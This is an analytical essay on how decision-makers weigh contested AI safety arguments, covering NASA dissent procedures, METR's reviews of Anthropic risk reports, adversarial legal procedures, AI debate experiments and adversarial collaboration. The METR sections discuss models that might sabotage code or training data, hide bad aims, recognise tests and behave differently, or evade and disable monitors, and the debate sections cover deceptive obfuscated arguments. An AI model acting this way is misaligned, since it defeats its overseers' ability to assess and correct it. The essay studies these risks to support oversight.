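Sometimes a decision-maker can't resolve an objection and decides to proceed anyway. NASA developed a formal procedure for this after the loss of Columbia. Its management rules for spaceflight projects give team members three options when they hear a decision: agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal the answer as far as the head of the agency. The decision and the reasons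 for it stay on the project's record.

A disagreement at NASA in June 2006 shows the uses and limits of this kind of openness. As NASA prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery, its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go". They feared that foam would come off parts of the fuel tank that NASA had not yet redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't fight the decision, because if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

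One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But he understood the objections he was overruling, which the managers of Challenger and Columbia arguably didn't. The objectors could accept his decision because there was a way to save the crew if their objections were right.

Recording a dissent doesn't reduce the risk of deploying an AI model, but it stops the decision-maker from claiming later that nobody mentioned the problem. It also leaves a prediction that people can check, for example that the model will disable more monitors within three months. Recording a dissent is a poor way to handle a doubt about an irreversible catastrophe, because the people harmed would have nowhere safe to go.

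### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's several reports on the risks of its own models, together with METR's reviews of them, are the fullest public record of unsettled points in frontier AI. METR sets out to judge Anthropic's argument rather than oppose it, so its reviews are not counter-cases. But they show how a careful outsider handles doubts that the developer hasn't resolved.

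#### October 2025: a pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4, which was already in public use, might take harmful actions on its own initiative that contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine routes, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk, not arguing that the risk met a target.

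METR gave each problem it found one of three grades:

- minor, if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion;
- significant, if it created real uncertainty about a claim but didn't affect the main conclusion;
- critical, if it was likely to affect the main conclusion.

METR also gave the main claims separate scores for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed, so it could accept a claim and still mark down the argument for it. For example, it agreed with the report's main conclusion that the risk was very low, but found significant issues with both the reasoning and the information.

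An early version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, 9 minor and 3 significant issues remained, some of them new. Two of the three significant issues concerned what Anthropic could learn by watching the model. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to hide bad aims without reasoning about them in writing, and that it might recognise tests more often than Anthropic allowed for. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage.

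Asking for details can lead a developer to revise its claims, as happened when METR asked how far Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which is worse evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model, however, and had been able to interview only one employee by the time it published.

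Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but they published the report with the reviews instead of waiting for consensus. This resembles NASA's approach, except that the public could read the objections.

#### March and May 2026: the right answer for the wrong reasons

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main worry was again that the model might recognise tests. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

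The gap between argument and conclusion was wider in May. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that can do research by itself could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the tests could no longer rule much out. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

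The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

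The survey had other problems:

- Its title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them, but not the people who had given the lowest answer, to clarify what they meant.
- One of those five never directly answered the question afterwards. Anthropic nevertheless reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

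METR saw no sign that the follow-up messages had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of them. It expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the missing answer, and it dropped that criticism from an updated version of its review.

METR also raised a problem that a better survey would not have fixed, which is that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. If models did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, the danger might come before the ability Anthropic was asking about.

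METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and because there were no credible reports of the model doing so after months of public use.

METR graded none of the problems critical because none of them changed its mind about the conclusion. It added that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and graded some of the problems critical if the answers were not good enough. The same flaw can therefore get a different grade depending on what else the reviewer knows. A decision-maker who reads "no critical issues" could easily think that the argument was sound, when METR had found it inadequate.

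#### October and November 2026: low risk, less confidence

Anthropic's next report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for automated research stayed at "low", though with less confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists residual doubts about misalignment, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities and may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably approve of listing these doubts, but listing them doesn't reduce them.

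Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

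METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two parts. Progress in AI capabilities must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and considered it plausible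 that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

Nobody could tell from such evidence whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR later measured the company's progress up to October, and its main analysis put the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If Anthropic had to show that it was below the threshold, it failed, but a critic who had to show the opposite would probably have failed too. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

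An early warning threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare. Waiting for proof that a system has crossed it leaves a company less of that time, so it seems wise to act when crossing it becomes plausible.

#### What METR could publish

Anthropic had some control over what METR published in all of these cases where the terms are public, and used it very differently.

| Review | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic did |
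|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | To check the text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Changed nothing |
| May 2026 | To redact sensitive information or veto publication | Used neither right |
| October 2026 | To redact any part or veto publication | Used neither right |
| November 2026 | To redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

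A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether the reviewer softened anything to avoid one. METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions during these checks in 2025 or in October 2026. In May it said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that predate the company's plan to give outside evaluators more access.

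In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions to its own report by their extent, the reasons for them, the balance with the public interest and whether they affected any disagreement. It found them small and justified. The redactions in November 2026 were much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company made them to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might increase the danger that METR was investigating. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR on points where experts might disagree.

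Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict, because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous reviewer from a friendly one. Cotra also thinks that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that producing new evidence is more urgent than checking existing arguments. If so, most unsettled points in a dispute about a frontier model are unsettled because evidence is lacking, and the decision-maker should lean towards ordering tests. When evidence has to stay secret, the decision-maker could at least let a second reviewer see it and reach an independent view.

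### Should a bad argument block a model that is probably safe?

In May 2026, METR's reviewer thought that the developer's argument failed but that its conclusion was true. A review like that poses an awkward problem for a decision-maker who receives it before deciding whether to release a model.

The argument for approving the model is that the decision should depend on whether the model is safe, not on how well the developer argued that it is. A decision-maker who has good evidence of safety from elsewhere shouldn't ignore it because the developer didn't supply it. Refusing the model over a badly designed survey doesn't help the patients the model would benefit. The earlier calculation for flawed arguments supports approval when the other evidence alone puts the risk below the threshold.

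The first argument for blocking release is that some of the outside evidence isn't available beforehand. METR relied partly on months of public use without trouble, so a decision-maker who had read Anthropic's argument before release would have had much less reason to agree with it. If regulators accept experience after release as a substitute for a sound argument, developers may learn to release first and rely on evidence that comes later. Letting outside evidence fill the gaps also rewards a developer for writing a poor safety case, since the reviewer does the missing work for free. The reviewer's own reasons may also get less scrutiny than the developer's, because the critic has been attacking the developer's argument.

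Whether to approve the model depends largely on whether the other grounds for thinking it safe existed before release and would survive a challenge. If METR's tests had shown before release that a model couldn't do research on its own, it would be strange to refuse the model because Anthropic had relied on a survey instead. But if the reviewer had only a general impression that the model was probably fine, the developer would not have met its burden, and the reviewer would be right to refuse or delay release.

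A decision-maker can reduce the conflict by ruling separately on the model and the argument, much as METR scores agreement and reasoning separately. The reviewer would write out the alternative grounds for believing the model is safe, and the critic could then attack them. If they held up, the decision-maker could approve the model but reject the developer's argument, and the developer could not reuse that argument for its next model. When the alternative grounds are mainly that the model is too weak to do much harm, as METR thought in October 2026, the approval should not extend to a more capable successor.

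## What a decision-maker can learn from opposed advocates

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports as a single neutral reader. A decision-maker could instead have a committed critic write a counter-case and hear both sides argue. This is roughly how the adversarial procedure works in English and American courts, where opposing lawyers find and present the evidence. Much of continental Europe uses the inquisitorial procedure, in which a judge directs the investigation. Economists have modeled the choice between these procedures, psychologists have run experiments on it, and AI researchers have tested whether a weak judge can learn the truth from two stronger AI systems that disagree.

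### When interested parties reveal the truth

Suppose a developer has run ten safety tests, the decision-maker knows this, and the developer can hide results but not forge them. If the developer submits only eight results, a sceptical decision-maker assumes that the other two were the worst possible. The developer therefore does better by revealing any result that is better than that, so the decision-maker learns all ten results, even though the developer is biased and nobody has argued against it.

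This works only if the decision-maker knows which tests exist and what the developer wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a well-informed and suspicious decision-maker may not need competition between the parties. When the decision-maker is neither, competition is not generally enough. But it can make up for the decision-maker's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side would like to reveal any fact the other would like to hide.

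That is probably the best theoretical argument for a counter-case, but the critic must have the hidden fact. Vaccari (2023) adds that the parties must have too much to lose by misreporting. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) finds that when experts lose nothing by misreporting and nobody can check their claims, even two perfectly informed experts won't reveal everything. It also finds that a second expert with a bias in the same direction as the first never helps. A developer's safety case therefore gains little from the endorsement of a consultant who also wants the release, at least where the decision-maker has to take the consultant's word for it.

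Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found the adversarial procedure strictly better than the inquisitorial one, even when the arbitrator was as well informed as the two parties on average. This is because the adversarial procedure lets the arbitrator place the burden of proof effectively.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, there is a 90% chance that the developer can prove it. If it is unsafe, there is a 30% chance that the critic can prove it. When neither side proves anything, the model is 87.5% likely to be unsafe, because a developer with a safe model would usually have had proof. The decision-maker should therefore refuse, and will be wrong only when the model is safe but the developer had no proof, which happens in 5% of all cases. A neutral investigator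 with the average of the two sides' knowledge would learn the truth 60% of the time and have to guess the rest of the time, and so would be wrong in 20% of cases.

In a 1996 working paper, Shin attributed the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. A decision-maker can learn more from a developer's silence when the developer is better informed.

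This supports giving the developer the burden of persuasion, but it is a weaker argument for including a critic than it might seem. In the example, the error rate would still be 5% if the critic knew nothing. The critic matters more when the developer's evidence falls short of proof, which is always the case for AI models because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

Other economists are less keen on advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial judge who compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence. Neither procedure is always better. If an AI model broke a rule in one test out of 1,000, the average is more useful for estimating how often it breaks rules. But if that one violation showed that the AI model can evade its monitors,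 the average would hide the most important fact.

Advocates' budgets also matter. Demougin and Deffains found in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they think the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because it lets the state control the whole investigation budget, whereas advocates can spend only what they have. A frontier developer has billions of dollars, while its critic may be a charity with a handful of staff.

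### Paying two advocates or one investigator

Finding evidence takes effort that somebody has to pay for. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two advocates can be easier to motivate than one investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains why. The decision-maker can't verify how hard anyone searched, or prove to a court what they found, so pay has to depend on the final decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence for both sides leaves that decision unchanged, and so is paid the same as one who finds nothing.

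A decision-maker can widen access to a model in limited release, narrow it or leave it unchanged. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a search for evidence in favour of widening costs £100,000 and has a 40% chance of success. A search for evidence in favour of narrowing has the same cost and the same chance of success.

With two advocates, each gets a reward only if the decision goes their way, which happens when they find something and their opponent doesn't. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. A reward of about £417,000 is enough to make the search worthwhile, and the expected payment to each advocate is £100,000.

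Now suppose one investigator does both searches and gets a reward whenever the decision changes. Searching for one kind of evidence gives a 40% chance of a change. Searching for both gives a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the findings sometimes cancel. The second search costs £100,000 and adds eight percentage points, so the reward has to be £1.25 million to cover that cost, and the expected payment is £600,000.

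| Chance that each search succeeds | Expected cost of two advocates | Expected cost of one investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £200,000 | £267,000 |
| 40% | £200,000 | £600,000 |
| 45% | £200,000 | £1.1 million |
| 50% or more | £200,000 | No reward is large enough |

The case for advocates is strongest when evidence is easy to find on both sides. It is weaker if the decision-maker can see how hard the investigator worked. A regulator can inspect an evaluator's notes, pay by the hour and reject a report that shows too little work, and many evaluators care about their reputations. A neutral investigator may then cost no more than the searches themselves.

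Beniers and colleagues mainly add timing to this model. If the developer finds good evidence early, a critic rewarded only for narrowing access may give up, because the critic can now at best keep access unchanged. The decision-maker could also reward the critic when access stays unchanged, but then the critic would sometimes be rewarded for doing nothing. They solve this by letting one side go first and setting the other side's reward afterwards. European governments budget roughly this way, with ministries asking for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

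In the example, the developer would file its evidence, and the decision-maker would then offer the critic £250,000 if it moved the decision one step back towards caution. With a 40% chance of success, the expected payment is £100,000, and nothing is wasted. But the decision takes longer or, if the deadline is fixed, each side has less time to search.

### When the developer controls access

These models mostly assume that the critic can find evidence, which is the assumption most likely to fail for frontier AI. Suppose the developer restricts access to its system so much that the critic's chance of finding evidence drops from 40% to 5%. In the example with two advocates, the critic would then look for evidence only if the reward were at least about £3.3 million, up from £417,000.

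Restricting a critic's access also makes it less informative when the critic finds no flaws. Suppose the decision-maker is 80% confident that a model is safe. If a critic with full access would have a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw when one exists, and finds none, the decision-maker can be about 93% confident. If restricted access lowers that chance to 5%, the same result raises confidence to only about 81%. In both cases, the developer could truthfully announce that an independent critic found nothing wrong.

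The assumption that the decision-maker knows which tests exist is also doubtful. Regulators can require developers to log every safety test, but a log doesn't cover tests a developer chose not to run.

The choice of tests can mislead even a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees every result. Suppose 60% of models are safe, and the decision-maker approves any model that is at least 90% likely to be safe. The developer picks a test that all safe models pass, along with one in six unsafe ones. A pass raises the probability that a model is safe from 60% to exactly 90%, so the decision-maker approves every model that passes, which is two-thirds of all models. The developer hides and forges nothing, but it has no reason to choose a more demanding test, which would only lower its approval rate. A critic has a reason to run a more demanding test, but needs access to the model to do so.

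### Experiments with people

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and Allan Lind asked people to judge an assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Some participants had first seen similar cases that led them to expect guilt. Everyone then heard the facts from either one presenter or two opposed ones. Their expectations affected their verdicts less when they heard two opposed presenters.

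That is encouraging for a company board that already expects to approve a release. But a related experiment in 1973 found a drawback. Law students investigated a dispute by buying facts, some working for one party and others for the court. Those whose first facts went against their client kept searching, and the judge ended up with evidence that looked more evenly balanced than the real facts were. Similarly, a determined developer could make the safety of a clearly dangerous model look like an open question, and a determined critic could do the same to a clearly safe one.

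Advocacy can also affect witnesses. Vidmar and Laird (1983) showed people an incident and then called them to testify for one party or for the court. Those who testified for a party described the incident in terms that favoured that party, though nobody had asked them to. An expert witness hired by a developer or a critic might easily do the same.

Management researchers have studied opposition inside organisations. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students solve a business case in three ways:

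- In consensus groups, everyone worked towards an agreed recommendation.
- In devil's advocacy groups, half the members made a recommendation and the other half criticised it.
- In dialectical inquiry groups, the other half proposed an alternative based on opposite assumptions.

Devil's advocacy resembles a counter-case that only undercuts the developer's argument, while dialectical inquiry resembles one that argues directly that the system is dangerous. Judges rated the recommendations from both methods higher than those from consensus. Dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision.

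Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than unchallenged expert advice, but that dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over expert advice. So the evidence is stronger for criticising a plan than for presenting a full opposing one.

The critic's sincerity may also matter. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups where a member really held a minority view with groups where someone argued for it on instruction. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any version of the devil's advocate did. In a companion experiment, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. A developer that assigns a few of its own engineers to write the counter-case might therefore become more confident without learning much.

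It is unclear how far these results apply to deployment decisions. Raters judged the quality of the business recommendations, and they can be impressed by an argument that looks thorough but is wrong. Nemeth and colleagues measured the ideas people produced, not whether anyone reached the right decision. The experiments also lasted only hours, and participants had almost nothing at stake. They are decent evidence that opposition makes people consider more possibilities, but only weakly support the claim that it helps people judge the risk of a rare catastrophe correctly.

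### AI debate

Unlike most of the management studies, AI debate experiments use questions with known correct answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lies would be easier to refute than to defend, so that a human could supervise systems that know far more than the human does.

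The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). Two language models read a story, then one defended the right answer to a question about it and the other defended a wrong answer, before a judge who couldn't read the story. AI judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% after a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

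The debaters were much weaker than today's models. Unusually, a tool also told the judge whether each of their quotations from the story was genuine. This comes close to the assumption in Milgrom and Roberts that parties can hide facts but not forge them. In a safety dispute, the equivalent would be to give the decision-maker direct access to the test logs, so that neither side could misquote them.

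How useful debate looks also depends on what it is compared with. An uninformed judge is easy to outperform, so a fairer comparison is with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In a 2023 experiment with human debaters, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Since a consultant is also an advocate, the experiment shows that two advocates are better than one, but not whether they are better than a neutral investigator.

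Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of question in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate also improved on letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information. When the advisers could choose which answer to defend, much as a developer chooses what to claim, judges accepted wrong answers less often after debates than after consultancies.

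A developer knows many things that a regulator doesn't, so debate might help the regulator. But debate's advantage depended on both debaters having the text. If only the developer has seen the model's training records, the set-up is closer to consultancy, with an opponent who can object but can't check the developer's claims against the records.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on more contentious questions. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two opposed AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall, with gains of about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for sceptics. These questions are a better model of a safety dispute than questions about a story, because the judges arrive with strong opinions. The smaller gain among sceptics suggests that debate is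 least effective for the people who most need to change their minds.

#### When persuasion wins

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, persuasiveness helped judges find the truth because both sides were persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when only one side is. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with AI systems, and the training methods and instructions that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer with a stronger model than its critic's could have a similar advantage in persuasion.

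Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave an AI judge a plain factual answer and a vigorous defence of a falsehood. The judge often chose the falsehood, sometimes with high confidence, even when the system defending it was fairly small. The exchange had only one round, which left no chance to expose the error. This is a reason to let the developer and the critic reply to each other over several rounds.

More rounds of debate don't help if nobody can locate the error. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose flaw the honest debater can't find, even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call these "obfuscated arguments". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate to prevent this, in which one side breaks the claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without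 much more computing power than its opponent, provided that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

A safety case may well lack this property. In the earlier example with 20 small doubts, the verdict changed completely when the estimate for each doubt rose from 0.1% to 1%. Also, one side was always right in these experiments, but in a deployment dispute both sides may overlook the hazard that matters.

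### AI systems as judges

A decision-maker with hundreds of pages to read might want an AI system to judge the arguments. Researchers have begun to measure AI systems' judgment against that of human experts, as *TasteVal* (2026) does for experimental research.

Judging safety arguments is harder to score. In the closest test so far, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The answer key consists of human opinions, and making it reliable took a lot of work. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four of them, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

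Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. After discussion, the figure was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion. They then kept only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the key on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

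The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance and the others were indistinguishable from chance.

The mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, which suggests that better judges may be possible.

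General ability doesn't seem to be enough. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

TASTE had models choose between proposals for future research, without any arguments for or against them, so it only indirectly tests judging a safety case against a counter-case. A low score only means that the models disagreed with the experts, who could be wrong. But a decision-maker who can't check the verdict has little reason to trust a judge that disagrees with the experts and changes its answer when the order of the options changes. For now, AI systems look more useful for narrower jobs that a person can check, such as finding contradictions between the two documents or confirming that a cited log contains what the developer says it does.

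A regulator could test its own procedure, with human or AI judges, by writing safety cases with known errors in them. Some judges would read only the safety case, others would also read a neutral review, and others would also read a counter-case. The regulator could then count how many errors each group caught and how many sound arguments it rejected. METR's complaint about Anthropic's planted faults applies here too, since judges catching obvious errors is weak evidence that they would catch subtle ones. But the test would compare advocates with a neutral investigator, which most AI debate experiments don't do.

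## Adversarial collaboration: the two sides write one document

The developer and the critic could write one document together instead of writing separate ones and leaving the decision-maker to choose between them. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree beforehand on tests and on what each result would mean. They then run the tests, usually with a neutral arbiter, and publish a joint report.

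An adversarial collaborator helps to plan a study, while a peer reviewer usually sees it only after it is finished. In a debate, each side tries to convince a judge and has no reason to help its opponent design a fair test. In a negotiation, the two sides might settle on a risk estimate halfway between their own that neither believes. Adversarial collaborators don't have to compromise, and they can sign the same report while disagreeing about what it means.

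The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual quarrel of critique, reply and rejoinder in academic journals. He and his colleagues at first presented it as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had published something similar in 1988.

### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, revised Kahneman's original protocol after trying it on a dispute of their own. Combined with later practice, it goes roughly like this:

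1. Each side describes the other's position in terms that the other accepts.
2. They look for the points on which the disagreement turns.
3. They design a test together. Before anyone runs it, each side says which results would change its mind and how it would interpret results it didn't expect. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can remember it differently later.
4. The arbiter controls the data and settles arguments about the design.
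5. Everyone assumes that the first test will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
6. They publish together, with a list of agreed conclusions and a separate closing statement from each side if they still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened.

For disputes that have no decisive test, McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose that the critic first write the strongest possible version of the theory under its author's supervision. The critic then raises objections, and the author tries to answer them using only what the theory already contains. The process ends when the critic concedes that a new argument answers the objection, or the author concedes that the theory needs revising.

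This could suit a claim like "there are only two routes to catastrophe", which no experiment can establish. If the author answers every objection easily, that would be a good outcome for a safety decision, but McQueen and Müller count such a collaboration as unsuccessful because there is nothing new to publish.

### What happened when scientists tried it

#### Linda the bank teller

Mellers and colleagues studied a famous puzzle about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

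Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, and worded the question clearly. Some people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" as both groups combined, so he suggested "bank tellers and are active feminists". Kahneman predicted that people would still make the mistake. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Different groups of students estimated each number, and the table gives their averages.

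| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students also judged one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: no other category (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: five other categories (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman. In the second, Hertwig's wording removed the mistake, which Kahneman hadn't expected. In the third, the mistake came back. The result depended on whether students judged other categories at the same time, which neither side had thought important at first. Each man admitted that his claim had limits, but they still interpreted the results differently.

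The results of a later replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, were closer to Kahneman's original view, so even a carefully planned joint study may need repeating.

#### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Killingsworth and Kahneman, with Mellers as facilitator, then reanalysed Killingsworth's data from 33,391 employed Americans who had recorded their mood on their phones (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*).

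They found both patterns. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all, but it kept rising among everyone else.

They also worked out how each side had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton had used a survey of yes-or-no questions that most people answered cheerfully, so they could distinguish unhappy people from happy ones but not happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the unhappy minority. A judge choosing between the two original papers would probably have missed both problems.

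But the part they agreed on turned out to be weak. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. They split the data there and fitted a line to each part without requiring the lines to meet, so their model had unhappy people's happiness jumping at $100,000. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, the evidence for any levelling off was not strong. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, argues for a plateau at around $200,000. Deaton, who took no part in the collaboration, didn't endorse its conclusions.

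#### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and the relevant network is probably at the back of the brain.

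*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions and the pass/fail criteria, which the consortium registered in advance. Neutral teams then recorded and analysed the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters.

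The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as the image was visible, but they didn't.

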